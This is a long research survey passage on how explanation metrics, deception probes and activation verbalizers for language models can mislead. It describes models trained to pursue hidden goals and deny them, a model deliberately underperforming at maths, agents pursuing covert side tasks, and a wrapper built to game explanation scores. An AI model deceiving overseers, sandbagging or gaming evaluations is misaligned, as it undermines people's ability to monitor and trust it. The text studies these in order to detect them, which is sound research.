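Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, tried to get good EVAL-X scores from explanations that clearly explain nothing. They use a simpler definition of encoding, in which an explanation encodes if its author had the predicted label but no other access to the model.

Their first method counts how often each word appears in positive and negative film reviews. Given a review and the model's verdict, it highlights the words in the review that most favour that verdict. The model classified 92.5% of reviews correctly. EVAL-X reached 83.7% from ten highlighted words, within the 10% drop the researchers allowed before calling an explanation encoded, and 92.4% from 100 words. The second method tries words on EVAL-X and highlights one that produces the right verdict. With direct access to EVAL-X,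 this gives a perfect match from a single word. For the case without access, the researchers trained four imitations of EVAL-X and combined their votes. This version passed on AUROC at every length and on accuracy from 50 words upwards.

The highlighted words are evidence about the review. "Dreadful" suggests a negative verdict, and a tool for finding passages that justify a label could reasonably show it. But the first method would highlight the same words for any two models that gave the same verdict, however differently they reached it. Hsia and colleagues note that EVAL-X serves less to explain the model than to justify the label. The EVAL-X score depends only on the output and the text, so it isn't evidence of how the model reached its verdict.

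In the other half of their paper, Hsia and colleagues attack two scores that do query the model. *Comprehensiveness* is how much the model's confidence falls when the highlighted words are deleted. *Sufficiency*, as they define it, is the model's confidence from the highlighted words alone minus its confidence from the full text. Both scores require running the model on text with words removed, which is easy to recognise. So they wrapped a model in a detector that leaves its behaviour on ordinary reviews unchanged but sets its confidence to 0 or 1 when the text seems to have words missing.

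The sum of the two scores can't exceed 1. The wrapper raised it from −0.05 to 0.77 for words highlighted at random, while LIME, the best unmodified method, scored 0.37. The wrapper didn't change the model's predictions or the highlighted words on ordinary reviews. Nobody is likely to use such a wrapper by accident, but the result means a good score depends partly on how a model handles text it would never normally receive.

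### Rationales that state the answer

A written rationale can give away the answer more directly, by stating it. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that a good explanation helps an observer predict the model's output. The observer, or *simulator*, is another language model. It predicts the output from the input alone, from the rationale alone, and from both. A rationale *leaks* if the simulator can predict the output correctly from the rationale alone.

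The raw gain is the simulator's accuracy with both minus its accuracy with the input alone. The leakage-adjusted score (LAS) computes this gain separately for leaking and non-leaking rationales, then takes the plain average of the two:

LAS = ½(gain among leaking + gain among non-leaking).

Suppose that 90 in every 100 rationales leak.

| Rationales | Number | Right from the input alone | Right with the rationale too | Gain |
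|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 900 | 540 (60%) | 891 (99%) | 39 points |
| Not leaking | 100 | 60 (60%) | 50 (50%) | −10 points |
| All | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 941 (94.1%) | 34.1 points |

The raw gain is 34.1 points, but LAS is only (39 − 10)/2 = 14.5 points. LAS is lower because the rationales that didn't give away the answer made the simulator worse, and they count for half of LAS but only a tenth of the raw gain.

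The adjustment changed the ranking of real systems. On a set of commonsense questions, the simulator reached 92.3% accuracy with rationales from a model that wrote them after choosing its answer, and 90.1% with rationales written by people. The model's rationales had an LAS of −1.3, compared with 14.7 for the human-written ones.

By the simulator's estimate, human rationales also leaked the answer, about 85% of them in the commonsense dataset and about 97% in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Hase and colleagues say that leaking doesn't make an explanation bad, and they want to measure whether a rationale has content beyond the leak. One question asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. A model's rationale was that if you run too hard, "you are likely to be exhausted". That is the reason for the answer, and it is hard to see how anyone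 could state it without giving the answer away.

Asking people to rate the rationales wouldn't have solved the problem. When Hase and colleagues collected ratings from crowd workers, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the simulator could predict the answer from the rationale alone. LAS did not correlate well with the ratings.

### What is wrong with the average

LAS gives the two groups equal weight regardless of size. In the invented case, each non-leaking rationale therefore counts as much as nine leaking ones. Getting ten more of the 100 non-leaking cases right would have raised LAS by 5 points, while getting the last nine leaking cases right would have added only half a point. When 97% of rationales leak, the other 3% still determine half of the score.

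If every rationale leaks the answer, the group of non-leaking rationales is empty and the score is undefined. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem for rationales that included the sentence "The answer is True".

The grouping also depends on the simulator's judgement. Three of the researchers behind LAS acted as the simulator on 600 examples. They could guess the answer from 87 of the 214 rationales that the language model had classed as non-leaking. However, splitting leakage into more than two levels typically made a difference of less than a point.

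Whether a rationale leaks depends partly on how informative it is. The marathon rationale, for example, leaks because it contains a good reason. Comparing rationales within each group therefore controls for something that good content helps to cause, which is the problem of bad controls. The vague and mistaken rationales may end up in the non-leaking group, so a negative gain there could mean that the system explains badly, or only that its better explanations are all in the leaking group.

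### Removing the leak

RORA tries to remove the leakage from a rationale instead of sorting rationales by it. It uses the conditional form of usable information, defined in the previous section, to measure how much a rationale adds to the question once the leaking part is gone. An earlier measure, REV, held fixed a bare statement of the question and answer. But if that statement already gives the answer, a good rationale has hardly any uncertainty left to reduce.

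RORA works in three steps.

1. A very simple classifier learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone. The words it relies on most are the suspected leaks. The classifier is deliberately too weak to follow an argument, so it should pick up only shortcuts.
2. A language model rewrites those words to fit each possible answer, while the correct label stays the same. Alongside "The answer is True" there is now a copy with "The answer is False", still labelled true.
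3. An evaluator trains on all the versions, with a penalty unless its predictions are the best available for every version at once. The rewritten words no longer track the label, so it has to learn to ignore them.

The score is the evaluator's average log-probability for the correct answer, minus the average for a model given only the question. Blanking out the leaking words would be easier, but the position of a gap can still reveal what was removed. In English, for example, a gap before the main verb can reveal that the missing word was a negative.

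Jiang and colleagues tested this on yes-or-no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human rationale for that question is a list of facts: Norris is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses.

| Rationale | RORA | Same measure without the three steps | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human list of facts | 0.115 | 0.121 | 0.024 |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.119 | 0.673 | undefined |
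| Question and answer as one statement | 0.043 | 0.505 | 0.131 |
| The answer alone | 0.038 | 0.673 | undefined |

With RORA, adding the answer to a good rationale barely changes its score, and the answer alone scores low. By contrast, LAS gave the empty restatement over five times the score of the human-written facts. RORA also ranked four language models by their rationales in the same order as human judges did. On individual rationales, its correlation with the human scores was 0.36, modest but much higher than REV's 0.05.

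The penalty in the third step needs tuning, because if it is too strong, the evaluator unlearns the useful content as well and every score falls towards zero. The first step can find only leaks that a weak classifier can detect, so it would probably miss a subtler signal, perhaps one in the order of the sentences. RORA also doesn't check whether the rationale is true.

The size of the score depends heavily on the evaluator. With a different evaluator, the human facts scored 0.381 instead of 0.115, although good rationales still ranked above empty ones. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, had already objected to such scores because they can change with the outside model that does the checking, even when the model being explained and its explanation stay the same.

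RORA is designed to measure whether a rationale contains reasons for an answer, which is its main limitation for understanding a model. A high score can't show that those reasons led any model to the answer. In the test they clearly hadn't, because the researchers supplied the answers and the language models then wrote rationales for them.

Sia and colleagues test an explanation by querying the model itself. If a model judges that a picture supports "The dog is barking at the girl", and the explanation is that a dog is an animal, they change the sentence to "The animal is barking at the girl" and check whether the model still agrees. Stating the original answer doesn't help an explanation pass this test. Jiang and colleagues reply that most free-text rationales are too complicated to turn into logical substitutions like this one.

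Practice has changed unevenly since then. In 2026 the paper on LIME and neural decision trees still relied on fidelity, while Karvonen and colleagues tested tools on edited prompts, where knowing the original answer isn't enough to predict what the model will do.

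## Probes whose labels coincide with what the model says

Most probes learn from labelled examples, and the same labels can fit two different properties. If the correct answer in every training example is also the answer the model was supposed to give, a researcher could call the resulting probe a truth detector or an expected-answer detector. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls it *perfect aliasing* when two candidate labels agree on all the training data. Nobody can then say that a probe fitted to that data measures one and not the other.

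### A game with an ally and a rival

Jayabahu studied aliasing in a game simple enough to record every candidate label. The system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message) gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In the main version, the user's message also contains a code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the model replies with a single letter.

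Here are the four labels for a trial in which the bit is 1 and the code is the one above.

| Label | What it records | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | The bit that the rules tell the model to report | 1 | 0 |
| Letter | Whether the prescribed letter is alphabetically first (0) or second (1) of the two | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Actual answer | The bit that the model reports | depends on the model | depends on the model |

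Jayabahu draws a new code at random for every trial, so knowing which letter comes next doesn't help to predict the bit. Without the code, the model would reply with the bit itself, and a probe that had only learned to predict the next character would look like a probe for the prescribed answer.

Suppose a researcher has examples only of honest behaviour, and so trains a truth probe on ally trials alone. On those trials, the labels for the truth and for the prescribed answer are identical. Training a probe for the prescribed answer would be the same calculation and produce the same weights, so the probe could equally be called a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe.

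On rival trials the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth. Say the probe gives scores of 0.2 and 0.6 to two rival trials where the bit is 1, and 0.5 and 0.9 to two where it is 0. As a truth probe, it should score the first two higher, and it does so in one of the four possible pairs, for an AUROC of 0.25. As a probe for the prescribed answer, it should score the last two higher, and it does so in the other three pairs, for an AUROC of 0.75. Every pair that is wrong under one name is right under the other, and ties count half under both, so on rival trials

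AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

A truth probe's score close to 0 on a deceptive model does not by itself show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it, because a probe for the prescribed answer would get the same score whether or not the model still represented the truth.

### Separating the labels

The remedy is to train the probe on ally and rival trials together, with the secret bit as the label. Jayabahu compared the two ways of training probes on models that had learned the game through rewards. The table gives each probe's AUROC for the truth on new rival trials, using final-layer activations from just before the model answers.

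| Model | Trained on ally trials | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, which lied to every rival (average of three runs) | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, which gave rivals a constant answer | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, which gave rivals a constant answer | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The truth was recoverable from Gemma's activations all along. The other two rows show that aliasing doesn't make a probe fail in a predictable way. Llama and Mistral had learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and their ally-trained probes mostly ranked rival trials by the truth. Even in Gemma, the ally-trained probe tracked the truth perfectly in some earlier layers and reversed only in later ones.

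Gemma never broke the rules with rivals, so its actual answer always matched the prescribed one. We therefore can't tell from those trials whether the reversed probe was tracking the rules of the game or the answer Gemma was about to give. If it was tracking the answer, it was only detecting the output slightly before Gemma produced it.

Retraining a probe for each new condition can also mislead. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, without changing its weights. One truth probe, trained on ally trials under a single wording and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials under the other fourteen. Probes retrained on ally trials for each wording scored between 0.080 and 1.000. On one wording, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986, although both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly. Someone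 with only the retrained probes might have concluded that the model's activations no longer represented the truth under that wording. Validation on held-out ally trials doesn't reveal the problem, because the labels coincide with what the model says on those trials too.

Freezing a probe isn't always better. Jayabahu trained a probe on both roles, then applied it without retraining to a version of the game in which the model has to work out the bit for itself. The probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while a probe retrained on that version reached 1.000.

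Jayabahu acknowledges that the comparison between the two kinds of training has limits. The probe trained on both roles had about 700 examples and the ally-trained probe had about 350, and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers. More ally trials couldn't have removed the ambiguity, but we don't know how much of the gain came from separating the labels and how much from the extra examples.

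A more serious limit is that the prompt states the bit, so the perfect probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt. The version where the model infers the bit, for example from two queue lengths and a comparison rule in the system prompt, helps a little. A probe on Gemma could read a stated bit by layer 4, but on an inferred bit it stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, so it wasn't simply reading a word copied from the prompt. However, no model deceived reliably in that version, so it doesn't reproduce the main result.

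### What a control task checks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a well-known check on probes, but that check guards against a different problem. A flexible probe could learn a task by itself, whatever the activations encode. To predict parts of speech, for instance, it might memorise that "dog" is usually a noun.

A *control task* gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

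| Probe on ELMo's first upper layer | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe gains 0.1 points on the real task and over 20 on the meaningless one, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first upper layer than on its second, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second.

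Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe, though. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) attributes control accuracy partly to the activations, because accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the trained language model was swapped for one with random weights. Pimentel and colleagues add that a lookup table with no learned parameters would solve the control task as well as anything could, by returning the tag stored for each word. Another way to rule out memorisation is to test only on words absent from the training data, as in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters.

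None of these checks can detect aliasing. A linear probe trained on ally trials would probably do badly with scrambled labels, so it would look selective. But the truth and the prescribed answer have identical labels on those trials, so the probe is equally selective for both. A probe that reads the model's upcoming answer can also be highly selective.

### The reporter problem

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) had already described a harder form of the same ambiguity. It imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, and picks a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. If a plan tampered with the camera, the AI's predictions would depend on the tampering even though the footage wouldn't show it. So the AI's developers train a *reporter*, an extra component that reads the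 AI's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

They can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer. Two very different reporters would do perfectly on those cases:

- The *direct translator* puts what the AI has worked out into human terms.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the plan.

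If a thief leaves a convincing picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe. Their answers are identical on the training data, so training has no error to correct in either. If people mislabel some training cases in a predictable way, the simulator fits the labels better than the translator does.

The easy cases are like Jayabahu's ally trials, but Jayabahu knows the secret bit on rival trials and can add those trials to the training data. In the vault, people can't label the cases that would separate the two reporters. As Jayabahu points out, a real monitor may have the same problem if nobody has yet caught its model deceiving anyone.

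*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that training can produce an agent that simulates its evaluator, even if the evaluator rewards correct answers and makes no mistakes during training. This can happen when the evaluator would make mistakes in some other circumstances and the training method has no preference among agents that perform optimally in training. The paper also proves that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally in all circumstances will simulate the evaluator.

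The first result establishes a possibility without giving its probability. Real training methods may favour some solutions over others that fit equally well, and Christiano and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious which reporter training would produce. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that use an agent's internals as well as its answers, which is one reason to use probes.

### What deception probes learn from

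Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probe, which reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999, learned from labels that coincide with an instruction in the prompt. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the probe's instruction-pair version. The researchers take a simple statement, such as one about blue whales, and insert it as the model's reply under two system prompts, one asking the model to pretend to be honest and the other to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell from the activations which prompt preceded the statement. The researchers leave out the statement's last five tokens, so the probe can't use whether the statement turns out to be true.

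This prevents the probe from just checking facts, but each label still records which instruction the model was given, so anyone could label the training set perfectly by reading the system prompt.

The tests were quite different from the training data, so the high AUROCs are evidence that something the probe learned from the instructions carries over to insider trading and deliberate underperformance. It might be an intention to deceive or a broader feature of unusual or fictional situations. The scores support using the probe as a detector on cases like those, but they don't show that it detected anything a reader of the transcripts would have missed. Testing that requires a text-only baseline.

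How far an instruction label departs from lying depends on how often the model obeys. If it lies at a rate h under the honest instruction and d under the deceptive one, and the two are equally common, Jayabahu shows that the labels "told to deceive" and "lied" agree in a share

½[(1 − h) + d]

of cases. A model that lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 85% when told to deceive gives 90% agreement. In another of Jayabahu's tests, every reply was inserted text that stated no value at all, so no reply was a lie. Probes could still tell the honest instruction from the deceptive one.

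Natarajan and colleagues tested a probe trained on the usual instruction pard on ten deception datasets, using Gemma 2 9B. Its AUROC averaged 0.689, ranging from 0.984 on a game that prompted the model to lie to 0.374 on a dataset that pressured the model to contradict facts it knew. Probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So the activations usually contained something that predicted the labels, but that may have been a peculiarity of each dataset.

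They also trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the choice of layer. They conclude that deception takes several forms and that each needs its own probe. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, although they used the test results to choose. Aliasing is another possible explanation, in which each pair of instructions makes "deceptive" coincide with something slightly different and each dataset exposes a different mismatch. Both explanations could be true, and under either one, the score of 0.374 doesn't show that the model had lost track of the facts.

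### Follow-up questions and text monitors

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also read activations after a follow-up question about the model's honesty, and others have adopted the idea. The meaning of the probe's score depends on who writes the reply. If the model writes it, the activations at that point contain a self-report, and the probe may only be detecting a confession. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) evaluates a probe of this kind, which reads the model's own "Yes" or "No".

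Hollinsworth and colleagues instead insert the reply themselves. They run the probe once with "Yes" and once with "No" and take the difference between the scores, so the words of the self-report are the same for honest and dishonest models. The probe can still use everything earlier in the conversation, but it can't use differences in the final reply, because the models didn't write it.

A more direct way to measure what a probe adds is to give its scores to a text monitor. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) compare a monitor that has only the transcript with one that also has the probe's score at every token. The *black-to-white boost* is the second monitor's performance minus the first's. This is the same subtraction as in conditional probing, with a language model combining the evidence. Parrack et al. call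 the boosts from existing deception probes "weak but encouraging".

If a text monitor improves only slightly when given the probe's scores, that suggests it already had most of the useful information, even if the probe does well by itself. It could also mean that a language model is bad at interpreting a column of probe scores, in which case the improvement understates what the probe adds.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained lie detectors for four large language models, first with only the reply text, then adding word probabilities, and then adding hidden layers one at a time from the output inwards. The activations helped beyond the text, but most of the benefit came from the hidden layer nearest the output, which the model uses directly to choose its next word. Access to that layer was crucial, while access to deeper ones was not.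 On types of lie absent from the training data, more access didn't always help.

### Keeping the prompt the same

If the system prompt reveals the label, one test is to put the true and false answers under the same system prompt. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) did this with 15 personas who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 answers from three models. For each question, the model gave a true answer as an ordinary assistant and a false one in character.

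They first tested each answer under the prompt that had produced it, then inserted both answers under the persona's prompt. In a separate test of compliance, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. For example, the model had to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices were "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

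| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Persona prompt for both | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
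| von Klinski and colleagues' own training set | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A text-only baseline that checks whether the system prompt names a persona would score 1.000 in the first column, higher than any of the probes.

Sharing the prompt removes that cue but reverses two others. When the prompt tells the model to be a flat-earther, a true answer is improbable and disobeys the instruction. The drops in the second column therefore don't show how much each probe relied on the system prompt. The compliance test isolates one of these two cues, and all but one of the earlier probes tended to rank the obedient wrong answer as more truthful than the disobedient right one. The exception was a probe whose scores were also inverted on some of the other tests.

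To train their own probe, von Klinski and colleagues added questions for which the system prompt requires the wrong answer, so that the truth and the prescribed answer differ, as in Jayabahu's rival trials. They note that the probe's perfect score on compliance was expected because they designed the training data to produce it. Its score of 0.976 on personas is more impressive, because the training data contained no personas. They still expect to find more misleading cues. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of their tests for specific cues, but only 0.171 when both answers shared the persona's prompt.

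How to interpret these results depends partly on what a deception probe should detect. For von Klinski and colleagues, a model lies whenever it contradicts what it would say as an ordinary assistant, so a probe should flag the medieval physician. The *Position* paper discussed earlier counted flagging a role-played medieval peasant as a false alarm, so no probe can pass both tests. If the aim is to detect an intention to deceive, the instruction-pair probe's score of 0.438 isn't obviously a failure, because neither answer involves that intention and a good detector should score about 0.5.

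### Falsehoods that the transcript can't reveal

Hollinsworth and colleagues give the best reply to this objection. They trained probes only on contextual falsehoods, which a reader can identify from the transcript, and then tested them on introspective falsehoods, which no reader could identify from the text.

Their training set, called FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. About three quarters are existing material with a follow-up question added. The combinations of honest and dishonest replies described earlier ensure that a "Yes" isn't always a lie. The researchers balanced the labels and controlled for transcript length and number of messages. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. They tried four probe designs, ranging from sets of linear probes to the *axial probe*, a small network that combines activations across tokens and six layers.

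The first tests used AI agents that had a normal task and sometimes a hidden side task. The probes had to identify the steps after an agent began the side task.

| Test | Best probe | Best text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The difference was larger at a strict threshold of 1% false alarms, where the best probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of these steps than a text monitor built on Kimi K3. This is a strong practical result, but the probe and the monitor had different information. The text monitors didn't get the agent's reasoning or its system prompt. The agent knew about its side task from an instruction, which its activations could contain. The model's self-report is a fairer comparison because it draws on the same context as the probe, and the best probes beat that too.

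The test on hidden goals comes closer to fully ruling out the text as an explanation. The researchers used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a secret goal and deny it. They asked each version about its own goal and about goals it didn't have, and removed its reasoning. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight versions, and for two more it was 0.81 and 0.83. The wording of the denials can't explain these scores, as the earlier pair of matching denials showed.

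The labels may still coincide with the model's familiarity with the topic. Each version lied about the goal it had been trained on and honestly denied having other goals, so a probe could do well by detecting familiarity instead of lies. The model that promoted a fictional cloud provider only to business customers is some evidence against this. Its training covered the same goal for both types of user, but the probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers and almost none of those to free-tier users. The probe's ranking for free-tier users was still better than chance, so familiarity may play some part.

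The eighth version had learned to underperform at mathematics, and the probe's AUROC on it was only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues again suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal. When they put an example of the underperformance into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. But the conversation then contained evidence against the model's denial, so someone reading the text might also have caught the lie.

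Cooney, Africa and Irving raise the same doubt about trained models in general, and report new evidence that such models may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. This doubt is a convenient excuse for probes that fail, but it also weakens the evidence from probes that succeed, because a probe that separates the labels perfectly may be detecting something other than a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that Cooney and colleagues found probes ineffective on hidden goals, so the larger training set and more flexible probes seem to have helped.

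Even on hidden goals, the axial probe did no better overall than the model's own next-word probabilities. In the hint test, it beat that baseline on three models, including the smallest Qwen, but the prompt in that test could reveal the lies.

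## Descriptions of activations that restate the text

A probe can only test for the property its labels define, whereas a verbalizer can describe an activation without anyone deciding in advance what to look for. That is attractive to an auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong with a model. But a verbalizer's descriptions are fluent even when they are false, and a reader can't tell from the wording of a correct description whether it reflects the target model's computation, the prompt or the verbalizer's own knowledge.

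### Four ways to put an activation into words

All four main methods insert the target model's activations into a second language model, which writes text. They differ mostly in how researchers train that second model.

*Patchscopes*, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no training if the second model is a copy of the first. Researchers take the activation at the last token of some text, insert it into a separate prompt, such as "What is the name of the city?", and let the copy continue. They hope the copy will use the activation as if it had computed it.

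In *latent interpretation tuning* (LIT), Pan and colleagues insert the activations from every token at one layer into the second model and train it to answer questions about them. The answers are known because an instruction in the conversation determines them. In an example that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reproduce, the user asks the assistant to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics in its next response. The question is how the assistant engages the user, and the right answer mentions paradoxes.

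*Activation oracles* use the same kind of question and two other kinds of training data. Anthropic turned seven classification datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text expresses a positive sentiment. It also trained the oracles to predict the text before or after the token where the activation was recorded. This task needs no labels, so it can use any amount of text.

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) answers no questions. It has two halves, both starting as copies of the target model. The verbalizer writes a description z of an activation h, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild h from z. Training minimises the average of

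‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR is the reconstructor. Untrained copies produce nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both halves on text summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they ask to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read each text. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. The usual score is the fraction of the variation in activations that the reconstruction accounts for. It is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and reaches 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

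Most of this training rewards facts about the text. Someone could answer the questions, judge the sentiment, supply the neighbouring words and write the summaries just by reading the conversation. Restating the text also helps with reconstruction, because the reconstructor began as a copy of the target model and can process the restated text much as the target processed the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions sometimes quote the context verbatim. The descriptions usually can't copy the whole context, because they are under 500 tokens and many contexts are longer.

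### Answers that need no activations

Li and colleagues tested Patchscopes and LIT on a task from earlier work on verbalizers. The target model reads about a subject, such as the United States, and the verbalizer has to give a related fact, such as the currency. As a baseline, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model the text and the question but no activations. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of fact.

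| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text and question only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Researchers scored Patchscopes leniently. They inserted the activation at each layer of the second model in turn and counted Patchscopes as correct if any of the resulting outputs contained the right answer.

LIT didn't have the text, so it must have got the subject from the activations. But once it has recovered "United States", it can supply "dollar" from its own knowledge. The test can't distinguish this from LIT reporting what the target model had computed about the subject.

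To test whether a verbalizer could answer the questions by recovering the input text, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild text from activations. They then gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary Llama, which answered the questions without any activations. When the rebuilding model had the activations from every token, Llama's average was again 0.64. It did better than LIT on which country a food comes from (0.59 against 0.45) and worse on athletes' positions (0.58 against 0.66). With only one token's activation, the rebuilt text was rougher, and this method matched Patchscopes on only about half the tasks. So a verbalizer could get most of its score by recovering the text, although this doesn't prove that it does.

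### People who don't exist

A better test needs a target model that contains information the verbalizer lacks. Li and colleagues built such models by training them on biographies of invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. The dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions. In the original, the attributes fit the names, so someone could guess a person's country from the name alone. The shuffled version breaks that link. In the fantasy version, the attributes are invented too.

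LIT's accuracy on country of origin was 0.72 on the original version, 0.03 on the shuffled one and 0.00 on the fantasy one. In fact, both methods scored zero on all six attributes in the fantasy version, although a separate check confirmed that the target model had learned them. On the shuffled version, the verbalizer's answers matched the original attributes better than the ones the target model had learned. It was apparently guessing from the names. (Patchscopes still got 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games there, probably because there are few common answers and it had many attempts.)

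Li and colleagues then trained the verbalizer itself on an enlarged set of fantasy people, with at most ten possible values for each attribute. They used it on a target model with the same training and on an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on these people. The accuracies below are averaged over the six attributes.

| Who had learned about the people | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Target model and verbalizer | 0.35 | 0.24 |
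| Verbalizer only | 0.37 | 0.27 |

If the verbalizer described only what the target model knew, the second row would be zero. Instead it is slightly higher than the first, so the target model's knowledge seems to have contributed little or nothing. Some of the correct answers may be guesses among ten options, but the verbalizer also had to learn those options from its own training.

The verbalizers may not have missed anything. A linear probe trained on the target model's activations averaged only 0.25, about the same as LIT, so the activations may not have held much accessible information about these people. The experiment is therefore better evidence that verbalizers make up answers than that they overlook information. It also tested only two methods, neither of them activation oracles or NLAs, and only models with 8 billion parameters.

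### Why good reconstruction doesn't make a description true

An NLA's description is scored by how well the activation can be rebuilt from it. Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that the description is accurate.

Suppose a verbalizer wrote "copyright" wherever it now writes "trademark", and the reverse, and the reconstructor swapped the words back before using them. Every rebuilt activation would be exactly the same as before. But when the user had asked about trademarks, an auditor would read that they had asked about copyright. The argument works for any one-to-one relabelling σ of the possible descriptions. If AV is the verbalizer and σ⁻¹ undoes the relabelling, then

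(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV,

so the relabelled pair gets the same reconstruction score as the original. What an auditor learns from the description does change, because it depends on whether the auditor and the verbalizer use words in the same way. Training rewards agreement between the verbalizer and the reconstructor, and nothing in that reward requires them to agree with anyone else.

The proof shows that an NLA can score well and still be misleading, but it doesn't show that real NLAs are. Real NLAs start from English summaries, which initially ties them to ordinary usage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the reconstruction score only slightly, so their NLAs don't seem to rely on a hidden code. But a false description stays false when it is faithfully paraphrased, so this check can't show whether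 the descriptions are true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions' claims about the text that the target model was reading, and found that a substantial share were false. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, a description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner started one NLA on implausible descriptions. It ended with a reconstruction score of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard NLA. A language model judged 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard NLA.

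Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes rather than details, and trusting a claim more if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. Both rules worked on claims about the text, but nobody can check them in the same way on claims about what a model was thinking, the claims auditors most want.

### Choosing the true account

Denamganaï also measured how much a reader learns from the descriptions. For each of about 95 real conversations, a language model wrote a short, true account of one aspect, such as what the user asked for, and up to eight false versions that each changed one or two claims. A second language model, the monitor, read an NLA's description of one activation near the end of the conversation and tried to pick the true account.

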